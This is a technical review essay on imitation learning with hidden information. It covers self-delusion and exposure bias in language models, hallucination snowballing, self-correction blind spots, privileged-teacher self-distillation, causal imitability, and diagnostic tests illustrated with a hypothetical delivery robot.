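Chat models already receive part of this information, because markers in the text separate the user's turns from the assistant's. But when developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, people or other models have written the assistant's turns. The assistant marker then indicates an informed author, which makes the problem worse. If a person answers a question from knowledge the model lacks, the example trains the model to answer in the tone of someone who knows the answer.

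### Retraining on outcomes

The padlock experiment by Douglas and colleagues distinguishes a false belief from missing knowledge. The model can learn the ten switch positions that never change, but only the expert knows the other five. The training text for each game lists the starting positions, then the switches the expert flips, then a token for success.

A smaller version, with three fixed and three changing switches, shows where the delusion comes from. Suppose the fixed switches are right, the others are at 000, and the lock is shut. The model flips these three one after another, and the lock stays shut at 100 and 110. An expert would make the third flip only if the code was 111, so in the recordings the lock always opens at this point. But the model has ruled out only three of the eight combinations, so its third flip has a one in five chance of opening the lock. Because it was trained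 on experts, it still predicts success with almost 100 per cent probability.

In the full game, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on expert games for 2,000 steps, then for another 2,000 on its own games, labelled with their outcomes. The second round of training corrected most of the false belief, cutting the delusion measure from 1.386 to 0.177. A model certain of success when its real chance was one in four would score log 4, or 1.386.

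The share of games solved, however, stayed near 17 per cent, probably because both versions of the model were already close to the limit for a player who flips each switch at most once, as an expert does. The five changing switches have 32 combinations, and such a player tries at most six of them, which opens the lock in at most 18.75 per cent of games. A player who knows that the lock will probably stay shut still doesn't know the code, but does have a reason to keep searching, and 31 well-chosen flips would cover every combination. The retrained model evidently made little use of this.

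Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining corrects the model's belief. The model's flips, unlike the expert's, are unrelated to the hidden code, so the success rates in the model's own games are the true ones. The correction requires a newly drawn code in each game and a real lock that responds to the flips.

A language model retrained on its own text, without any such response, would learn nothing about its errors. Suppose it writes 1,000 answers, half naming Maxwell and half naming Jones, and each continues as if the name were correct. Training on them would again teach the model that whoever names an author is right. If someone checked the answers and added the results to the text, a correction would follow about half of them. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data only confirms its delusions. The padlock result is compatible with this warning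 because the lock supplied the corrections.

### Explanations for a wrong answer

For large models, the evidence is harder to interpret. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training would produce false statements even if the training text contained no errors. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer a question only if it knew the answer. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's argument explains where a first guess can come from, but not why a model would then defend it.

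In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps, such as whether a number is prime. In over 95 per cent of cases, the models began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

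The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent, so the models could often reject a claim they had just made. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing and attribute it to training that rewards text consistent with what came before.

Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced errors. They made no errors on questions about US senators and got at most 10 per cent of the prime number questions wrong. But in about 95 per cent of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim.

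Self-delusion could explain this. A person who writes that a number isn't prime has normally found a factor first, so the sentence is evidence that a factor exists. But exposure bias is also possible. Whether 9677 is prime follows from the question, so a perfect model of accurate text would never have written the wrong answer. The model may not even hold a false belief, because a factorisation is the natural continuation of a text that has said a number isn't prime. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

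The same doubt applies to the running totals that Sinha and colleagues studied. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of Qwen3 models but had them keep a counter, which they wrote down and read back at every step. The counter stayed accurate where the running totals had not, because each step only added one. Reading its own output is therefore not enough to make a model fail. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

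### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own turn. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. The mistakes ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. The blind spot is

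1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's turn).

A model that reached the right answer 20 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second would have a blind spot of 75 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 models that don't reason before answering was 64.5 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, it was 41.4 per cent.

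The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7 per cent of the time when the error was in its own turn, but 86.8 per cent with "Wait" added. With thinking mode on, it was right 84.3 per cent of the time.

Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. In five common datasets for models that answer without reasoning first, a typical answer contained no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, a typical answer contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

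Self-delusion and exposure bias could both explain why a language model stands by its own guesses. If assistants in the training data almost never make mistakes, a model can reasonably infer that whatever the assistant says is correct. When the model is the assistant, it then treats its own guesses as correct, which is self-delusion. The model has also had almost no practice continuing after an assistant's mistake, which is exposure bias. Training on examples of corrected mistakes addresses both problems, because the examples make mistakes more familiar and show that an assistant's statements can be wrong.

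The test doesn't show that models recognise their own writing either. The model hadn't written the inserted mistakes, and only the markers indicated whose turn it was. Tsui therefore draws conclusions only about the role in the conversation, not about authorship.

The effect was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made themselves. When Tsui moved these mistakes to the user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. This is a minimum for how often the models knew enough to correct themselves, because a model may overlook an error that it could have found. The models may not have known enough to catch many of the others. The recognition rates in the snowballing study were much higher because its questions were chosen to produce claims that are easy to check, and the models had to judge only one claim at a time.

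### Hiding a model's answer from it

The closest test of self-delusion is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second message, they gave the model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half of the tests they left the model's first answer visible, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

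The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its answer, in per cent.

| Test | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Invented cities, with latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

When the advice was blank, seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, so its confidence should have stayed the same. Instead, its confidence exceeded the correct level by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average error of 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Self-delusion would produce this pattern, and Kumaran and colleagues likewise suggest that visible answers act as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them".

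Exposure bias is a poor explanation here because the model was well calibrated after "My answer is xx", which is an odd sentence compared with the ordinary "My answer is b".

The last row of the table is more surprising, because Gemma was influenced only by the answer labelled as its own. Another model's answer should have mattered more, since it would be evidence about the city and not a repeat of Gemma's earlier guess. The result could arise if training had taught Gemma to treat the assistant's turn as reliable, but Kumaran and colleagues attribute it to a drive for self-consistency.

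They can't tell these two explanations apart from their measurements, because they calculated confidence from the probability that the model would write "a" or "b" next. If assistants in the training data rarely contradict themselves, an answer becomes more probable once it is visible, even if the model is no surer of the latitude. The model's words would then be evidence of how the text will continue, as in the "salt lake" example.

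Kumaran and colleagues ruled out blind copying. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time but changed its own answer only 8.8 per cent of the time. This doesn't exclude self-delusion, because the question itself provides overwhelming evidence against the wrong answer.

The models also didn't resist advice in general. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. In the other half of the menu conversation, the assistant similarly gives in as soon as the customer objects.

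If seeing its own answer inflates a model's confidence, asking about confidence first should help. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models how confident they were about a set of questions, then asked separately for the answers. This order significantly reduced overconfidence on two difficult tests. The result is consistent with self-delusion, but it could also occur because a model that hasn't answered yet has no earlier answer to defend.

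### What reinforcement learning changes

Most chat models learn from feedback on their own answers, often through reinforcement learning from human ratings. Douglas and colleagues expect this training to reduce self-delusion because it resembles the retraining in the padlock game. Esanu argues that such training reduces exposure bias but does not remove the confounding.

Which of them is right probably depends on what the feedback is based on. A rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper can't mark "Maxwell" down, so the false inference survives. A test with a known answer can show that the guess is wrong, but it may still reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. The padlock model, in contrast, had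 to predict whether the lock would open, so training corrected its belief directly.

There is little direct evidence here on how reinforcement learning affects calibration. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma's raw scores by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy, which turns a stated 99 per cent into about 80 per cent. But they didn't test the same model before reinforcement learning, so the overconfidence could have arisen earlier. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes models too deferential to advice, and propose testing models trained without it.

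Models trained to reason before they answer give mixed results. In Tsui's tests they had little or no blind spot, and Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in a running total didn't affect them. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible. The improvement Tsui found can also be achieved without reinforcement learning. Two Llama models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, including its corrections, lost 84 per cent of their blind spot on average.

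## Teachers that see information the student lacks

A language model that states its guesses as facts might learn better from a teacher with access to the facts. In 2026, researchers tried this for mathematics, using two copies of the same model. The student copy sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher copy also sees the worked solution, and gives its own probability for each token of the student's answer. The student trains on its own text, which removes exposure bias. But the teacher's probabilities depend on a solution the student can't see, so the method brings back a hidden variable.

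### The imitation gap

Suppose a door has a four-digit code that changes every day, and a note in a nearby drawer gives today's code. An expert who knows the code types it in without opening the drawer. A student who doesn't know the code tries the door while the expert labels each step with the right action, as in counterfactual teaching, and every label is a digit. The student correctly learns that all digits are equally likely, so it has no false beliefs about the code, but it opens the door only once in 10,000 attempts. It could succeed every time by reading the note first, but the expert never labels opening the drawer as the right action.

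The imitation gap is the loss that remains because the best behaviour for an informed expert differs from the best behaviour for an uninformed imitator. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, introduced the term and proved what the student learns. Let s be the full situation and o the part of it that the student observes. The policy that best fits the teacher's labels is then

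π(o) = the average of π_teacher(s) over all situations s that look like o,

with common situations counting for more.

One test of this problem is a game called Poisoned Doors. In a version with four doors, the first door needs a long code that never changes and has a reward of 1 behind it. One of the other three, picked at random each time, has a reward of 2, and the remaining two each have a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and goes straight to it. A student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three doors at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67 on average. It could earn 1 every time by learning the code, but the teacher never uses the first door. In the experiment, methods that only imitate, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, probably because it learned to avoid the other doors but never found the code.

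Another example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The student starts in the middle, ten steps from either end, and can see only one step ahead. A sensible student walks towards one end and turns round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is and always walks towards it, so until the student sees an end, the teacher's advice is equally likely to be left or right. A student that imitates the teacher therefore moves at random until it sees an end, and needs about 91 steps on average.

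Self-delusion would help in this corridor. In the teacher's own runs, a first step to the right means that the goal is on the right. A policy cloned from those runs would keep going right after its first step and soon see an end, although the recordings contain no example of what to do if the goal isn't there. Training on labels for the student's own histories corrects the false belief but also removes the persistence it caused.

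In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues also varied how far the teacher and student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

### When no imitator can match the expert

In Poisoned Doors, an uninformed student could earn 1, but imitation earns −0.67. In other tasks, no student can match the teacher without the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film motorway traffic from above. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also responds to. In a simplified version, the driver chooses between two actions, and the right one depends on both the traffic and the light. The driver is always right and earns 1. Without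 the light, either action is equally likely to be right, so every policy that can't see it earns 0.5, including a perfect clone.

They call a task imitable if the recordings are enough to find a policy that does exactly as well as the expert in every world that fits the causal graph. They prove that a single-action task is imitable if and only if it meets the imitation backdoor condition. The motorway task fails because the hidden tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If the light affected only the action, ordinary cloning would match the driver.

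A hidden variable also does no harm if the imitator can reconstruct it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a driver responds to car horns that a self-driving car can't hear. Whether a horn sounds depends on the cars in front, behind and to the side. With cameras in all three directions, the imitator can work out what the driver heard and match the driver exactly. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

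Sequences of actions are harder, because an expert's early action can carry information that the imitator's can't. One example from Kumor and colleagues amounts to a game with two coins. The expert sees the first coin and calls it aloud. A screen then shows whether the coins match, and the expert repeats what it shows. The expert wins if the two statements together describe the second coin, which they always do. The imitator can't see the first coin and has to guess it, so learning whether the coins match tells it nothing about the second. It wins half the time whatever it says next. An older condition for sequences of actions wrongly counts this game as one that can be imitated, so Kumor and colleagues replaced it with one that accounts for the imitator also choosing the later actions.

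These results concern exact matches in every possible world, so an imitator can still do well in some situations. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, describe recordings of drivers that leave out the speed limit. The imitator learns the drivers' average speed, which is too fast for winding roads and too slow for motorways. But in heavy traffic, drivers ignore the speed limit, so the imitator can match them. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* argues that its robot in the windy maze can come close to the expert but not match it exactly.

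### A model that teaches itself from the solution

On-policy self-distillation applies this kind of teaching to language models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, describes the original version as on-policy distillation with a different teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason in its own way. The student's answers are at most 1,024 tokens long, and the loss is the forward divergence KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over all positions in the answer.

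In a variant called SDPO, the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed.

Self-distillation doesn't require a larger model, and it gives the student feedback on every token. The usual alternative is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to a problem and rewards those with the right result. According to Robert and Qader, GRPO typically generates eight answers per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, while the first paper on self-distillation reported results as good or better from a single short answer. However, a self-distillation training step took about twice as long.

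### What remains after averaging

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, worked out what such a student can learn. Let H be the text so far and U the hidden information. The teacher's distribution for the next token is q_U, its average over everything U could be, given H, is q̄, and the student's distribution is π. Then

E[KL(q_U ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_U ‖ q̄)] + E[KL(q̄ ‖ π)],

where E means the average over training. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the student. It equals the mutual information between the teacher's token and U, which measures how much the hidden information influences the teacher's choice. Training can reduce only the second term, and that is zero when the student matches q̄. This is the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues with the unavoidable loss written out.

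Suppose the door has only two possible codes, A and B. If the code is A, the teacher gives "type A" a probability of 0.89, "type B" 0.01 and "read the note" 0.10. If the code is B, the teacher swaps the first two probabilities. The student learns the average, which is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and its loss stays at 0.57 however long it trains.

Feng and colleagues show that a student trained to minimise the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), instead learns a geometric average, which favours actions that the teacher might take whatever the hidden information is. In the door example, the probability of reading the note rises from 10 to 35 per cent. But this only works if the teacher sometimes reads the note.

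They also prove that a perfect teacher may have nothing to teach. In their example, an answer is a string of T zeros and ones, and it is correct if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability

2 × (1/2)^T = 2^(1−T),

or 1 in 512 for T = 10. The teacher sees the student's whole answer and recommends its last digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the answer itself, it would always succeed. But the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written before it, so the teacher's average advice is a coin toss, which the student already follows. Training changes nothing.

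The student has all the information it needs, since it could succeed every time by repeating its first digit. Ordinary cloning would teach it this rule if the teacher wrote the training strings, because each would consist of a single repeated digit. On-policy training fails because the teacher gives advice on strings that already contain different digits, and that advice depends on a digit still to come.

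How far this theory applies to mathematics problems depends on what counts as hidden. *DemoPSD* (2026) and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) call the mutual information irreducible, but a problem determines its answer, and each training problem usually comes with one recorded solution. A student with unlimited capacity could memorise these solutions and remove the gap on the training problems, though this wouldn't help it with new ones. For a real student that can't work out the solution in advance, the solution acts much like a hidden variable. In PAST, the teacher also sees how the student's attempt will continue, so some of the information is strictly hidden.

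Feng and colleagues prove that if the teacher's advice raises the chance of success on average when the student writes the rest of the answer, this improvement survives averaging.

### Teachers that don't hesitate

A teacher that has read any solution to a problem doesn't need to look for one or check its work, so it answers confidently. Averaging over many solutions therefore doesn't remove this confidence, and the student learns it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave the model 100 fairly hard problems with different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

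| Help given with the problem | Average score | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote while seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. When the model had written the answers unaided, its score on the 2024 AIME competition changed little, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. When it had written them while seeing the full solution, its score fell to 20.2 per cent.

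On-policy training didn't prevent the damage. When the teacher saw the full solution, SDPO lowered the model's AIME score by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. In chemistry, SDPO had shortened answers and improved scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of problems, because a narrow set of similar problems requires less exploration than mathematics does.

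The answers written with help were also much shorter, so these results alone don't show that the words of doubt matter. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned them on 800 of the correct answers. Afterwards, the models corrected themselves less often and reasoned worse, even though no teacher had seen a solution.

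But a loss of hesitation can't explain every result. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found that teachers given a solution discouraged words of doubt whether students wrote short, direct answers in training or long ones with explicit reasoning. Yet the students that wrote short answers improved, while those that wrote long ones became worse than the untrained model. Reducing the training pressure on words of doubt barely changed how often students used them. The two kinds of training also differed in how much of each answer the teacher judged, so the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

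In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and gave step-by-step hints to only the teacher, only the student, or both. When only one had the hints, the student did slightly better at first than it did without hints, but later got worse. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, also collapsed. When both had the hints, the student improved less than it did with none. Yu and colleagues call this pattern privilege illusion, because part of the teacher's apparent advantage comes from information rather than ability.

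The collapse in entropy is more likely to come from the confidence that informed teachers share, or from a loss that favours the teacher's most likely tokens, than from averaging alone. Averaging usually spreads probabilities more widely, as it did between the two door codes. Entropy can also be a poor guide to variety. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The self-distilled model still had higher entropy than a model trained with GRPO.

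*Self-Distilled RLVR* attributes the decline to the hidden information leaking into the student. *CEPO* (2026) gives the same explanation and finds that both the original method and SDPO did worse than the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. Both papers propose competing methods, which creates an incentive to find such failures.

Leakage in this sense is a property of the training signal. Separately, a student might refer in its answers to a solution it never saw. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) checked for this in answers to TauBench, a test for models that use tools, and found that the share of answers revealing the teacher's extra information didn't increase during training. This was a single test with a different training method, but it suggests that students can learn from an informed teacher without starting to refer to information they never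 saw.

### Using rewards where imitation fails

Reinforcement learning can teach the student behavior that an informed expert never demonstrates. If the student opens the drawer, reads the code and gets through the door, the reward makes it more likely to open the drawer again.

ADVISOR, a method by Weihs and colleagues, sets how much the student relies on the teacher and how much on rewards in each situation. It trains a second policy purely by imitation, using only what the student can see, and measures the distance d between that policy and the teacher. Imitation gets weight e^(−αd), where α is a setting, and reward-based learning gets the rest. In Poisoned Doors, the second policy can only guess among three doors, so d is log 3. With α = 4, the weight of imitation is 1/81, and the student learns almost entirely from rewards. If the second policy can reproduce the teacher's action, d is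 near zero and the student imitates.

ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in Poisoned Doors. Methods that imitated first and then used rewards, or mixed the two in fixed proportions, scored −0.17 at best. In a realistic simulation where an agent had to reach a given point in a building, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 for reinforcement learning and 76.7 for imitation. When the agent had to find an object instead, reinforcement learning ended slightly ahead, at 31.6 per cent to ADVISOR's 29.9.

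For language models, *Self-Distilled RLVR* uses the reward to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only to determine by how much. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the informed teacher gave it 0.4. The token then gets more credit than the average token if the answer is correct, and less blame if it is wrong. The teacher therefore can't push the student towards a token in a failed answer merely because the solution contains it. The method also limits the size of both adjustments.

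But the student can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. In the string example with ten digits, one answer in 512 earns a reward, which is enough to learn from. With 30 digits, only about one in 537 million does.

### Adapting the teacher to the student

PAST trains the teacher as well as the student. The teacher sees the reference solution and the student's complete attempt. If the attempt was correct, the teacher learns to give the same probabilities as the student, so the student doesn't need to change. If it was wrong, training rewards the teacher for each correct answer it writes, but penalises it for using tokens to which the student gives low probability. The student then trains on the teacher's probabilities for its original attempt.

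A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 38.6 per cent on three mathematics competitions before training, 42.8 after ordinary self-distillation and 48.4 after PAST. PAST's 5.6-point advantage over ordinary self-distillation has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 to 8.3. Showing the attempt to an untrained teacher added 0.6 points, and training a teacher that couldn't see the attempt added 0.1, so nearly all of the gain required doing both.

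A test without the penalty shows that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The teacher's success rate rose from 73 to 79 per cent, but the student's score fell from 47.6 to 43.4 per cent. The result comes from a single run, but it fits Feng and colleagues' theory, because advice that depends heavily on hidden information mostly averages out. With a 4-billion-parameter model, also trained once, PAST's advantage over ordinary self-distillation shrank to 0.8 points, and it scored lower on one of the three competitions.

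DemoPSD leaves the teacher unchanged and lets the student ignore it where they disagree too much. Robert and Qader say this method beat GRPO and SDPO. It treats strong disagreement as a sign that the teacher's advice depends on the solution, but the teacher may also disagree because the student has made a mistake.

DOPD tries to separate these two cases by giving the hint to both models before comparing them. Suppose the teacher, with the hint, gives a token a probability of 0.8. If the student would give it 0.75 with the same hint, the student mainly lacks the information. If the student would still give it only 0.2, it probably lacks the ability, and DOPD makes the student learn more strongly from the teacher. Leaving out the 20 per cent of tokens with the largest differences roughly halved the students' gains, while leaving out the 20 per cent with the smallest differences hardly mattered.

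Across eight benchmarks, DOPD raised the student's average from 39.1 to 51.4 per cent, close to the teacher's 52.8. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 43.9 per cent, but it used no hints, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing tokens. DOPD also needs a teacher more capable than the student, because two identical copies given the same hint would initially have no difference to measure.

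### Choosing what the teacher sees

Engineers can also give the teacher less information, or a different kind. Robert and Qader propose a rule from robotics that information hidden from the student helps only if the student can reconstruct it once deployed. They cite a driving simulation in which the teacher saw an exact map of the scene. The student had only a camera but could recover most of the map from the images, just as the car without a microphone could work out when a horn had sounded.

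Several experiments fit this rule. The review reports that Yu and colleagues varied the hints the teacher saw. The student scored 59.5 per cent on one benchmark when the teacher saw only the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw an outline of the steps without the calculations. In another study the review cites, the teacher saw a critique that kept the correct parts of the student's attempt and rewrote only the mistakes. This did 5.3 points better than showing the teacher the reference solution.

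Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found smaller differences. They replaced the full solution with the name of a strategy, a general way of looking at the problem, or the type of problem. The best of these hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points in a model with 4 billion parameters and by 1.6 points in one with 8 billion, but the full solution worked best in a model with 1.7 billion. In the two larger models, the final answer alone did about as well as the full solution, although a student can't reconstruct the answer without solving the problem. Differences this small are uncertain, because each competition they used has only 30 problems and they reported the best score during training. But the results suggest that the rule is too strict and that the best hint depends on the student.

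Some of the benefit doesn't come from the hidden information. Zhang, Chow and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short, direct answers, with a teacher that was set to reason before answering. The model gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution and 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem. It gained 2.4 points when the teacher saw either the correct answer or a full record of the reasoning, and 3.1 when the teacher saw a polished solution. The advantage of the polished solution over no solution was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of information. Most of the improvement apparently came from the difference between the teacher's reasoning mode and the student's direct mode, since a student that learns to imitate a reasoning teacher in its direct answers may also reason better when allowed to.

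## How to tell the failures apart, and which remedy fixes which

When an imitator repeats itself, the cause could be drift, a misleading input or a false inference about something the expert knew. A remedy for one of these may be useless or harmful for another. For example, changing what the expert sees can help only if the imitator is failing for lack of information. Held-out error is low in every case, so it can't separate the causes. Four tests help to do so, each by changing one thing and measuring how the imitator then performs in use.

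### Four tests

The table gives the prediction for each failure, assuming that it is the only one present.

| Test | Compounding errors | Causal confusion | Self-delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, varied demonstrations and an adequate model | Failure disappears | Failure disappears | Failure remains |
| Giving the imitator what the expert knew | Failure remains | Failure remains | Failure disappears |
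| Masking the suspect input | Failure remains | Failure disappears | Repetition stops, ignorance remains |
| Looking only at histories common in the demonstrations | No failure | No failure | Failure remains |

A program can supply unlimited demonstrations, as one did for Vuorio and colleagues, but people can't. With human demonstrations, an engineer can train on a quarter, half and all of the recordings and check whether performance in use improves. If it doesn't improve, that doesn't prove self-delusion, because the extra recordings may be too much alike, as the kart's laps were, or may never show the pedestrian without the brake lamp. Even the full set may be too small, as it was at first for the robot that swapped mugs.

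To test whether missing information caused the failure, Vuorio and colleagues trained a second imitator the same way, except that it also received the hidden variable. It did much better on all three control tasks. But this improvement alone doesn't show that the first imitator believed something false, because an imitator that lacks information may just not know what to do. The student at the door with a daily code, for example, had no false belief about the code. It didn't know the code, and would have got in if told.

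An experiment by Swamy and colleagues illustrates the ambiguity. A simulated four-legged figure received its target speed only at step 200. Every policy's actions then moved closer to the expert's, especially those of policies trained with DAgger. Those policies had learned from their own histories, labeled by an expert who knew the target speed, so self-delusion probably didn't cause the errors that disappeared.

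Masking works best if the engineer retrains the network without the suspect input, because a blank input is itself unfamiliar to a network that has never received one. If masking doesn't help, the suspect input may still be at fault, because another input can carry the same information, as velocity did for Lee's drone.

The result is hardest to interpret when the suspect input is the history. Wen and colleagues point out that a policy that sees only a single camera image can't copy its last action, but it also can't tell how fast the car in front is moving. According to Spencer and colleagues, policies often need access to their past actions in order to behave smoothly. If the expert knew something the imitator can't observe, the history may be the imitator's only way to infer it.

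In the five-armed bandit, masking past pulls can stop an imitator from repeating its first arm, but it doesn't raise the average score. An imitator that always repeats its first arm has the best arm in a fifth of its runs. Without any record of its pulls, it would choose at random each time and pull the best arm a fifth of the time.

The remaining test is whether it matters who acted. Swamy and colleagues describe a cloned policy as behaving as if the expert had taken every action so far and had only now handed over control. An engineer can arrange a real handover and compare it with runs in which the imitator reached the same history by itself. A self-deluded imitator does well after the handover, because the expert's past actions are evidence of what the expert knew, but does badly after its own actions. With the other two failures, the same complete input leads to the same result whoever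 acted, and the errors come from inputs that are rare in the demonstrations.

Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of its commands so that the body's own movements aren't mistaken for outside events. Researchers suspect this is why people can't tickle themselves. A cloned policy has no comparable signal to mark which actions were its own.

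Long histories rarely repeat exactly, so an engineer has to match them on a few features, and a poor choice of features can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose we compare all the moments when a car has been standing for five seconds, but ignore the traffic light. A policy that copies its last action is usually right in the recordings, where the light is mostly still red, and wrong in its own runs, where it stays stopped after the light turns green. The two cases would seem to differ only in who was driving, and we would mistake copying for self-delusion.

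### A robot that won't cross the road

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by imitation, using recordings of people steering it remotely. The robot receives a camera image, its speed and its last few actions. In use, it gets stuck for minutes at 40 per cent of clear crossings. There are three possible explanations.

The robot may be repeating its own last action. If operators made ten decisions a second and typically waited ten seconds for traffic, then 99 of every 100 "wait" decisions were followed by another "wait". A policy that repeats its last action would be wrong only once per crossing.

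It may instead be suffering from self-delusion. Suppose the operators had a microphone and could hear vehicles behind a bend, but the robot has none. A hidden vehicle is approaching at 20 per cent of the crossings that look clear, and operators wait with probability 0.95 if they hear one and 0.05 if they don't. The robot's first decision is then "wait" with probability

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23.

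In the recordings, when an operator waited at a crossing that looked clear, the operator had heard a vehicle in 0.19/0.23, or 83 per cent, of cases. After the robot itself waits once, it therefore waits again with a probability of 79 per cent, although the chance of a vehicle is still 20 per cent.

Or the robot may have drifted, arriving half a metre to one side of the ramp and facing a hedge. The operators always stopped squarely at the ramp, so no recording shows what to do from there.

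The table gives invented results for each explanation, as the percentage of clear crossings at which the robot gets stuck.

| Test | Copying | Self-delusion | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Twenty times as many varied recordings | 4 | 40 | 6 |
| Microphone added, policy retrained | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Speed and past actions masked, policy retrained | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Only crossings reached with a common history | 2 | 40 | 2 |

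Masking gives the same figure for copying and self-delusion, but the two robots aren't equally safe. The robot that was copying now crosses when the road is clear. The robot without a microphone no longer waits for minutes either, but it still can't hear hidden vehicles and will drive out in front of some of them. An engineer who counted only stuck robots would think masking had fixed both.

More recordings help with both copying and drift, so masking is the better way to tell them apart. The engineer could also place the stuck robot squarely at the ramp. A robot that had drifted should set off, while one that was copying should keep waiting.

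Real results would be less tidy, because one robot can have several faults, and several changes may then each help a little. Lee's drone, for example, had both a copying problem and a poor view of the way ahead.

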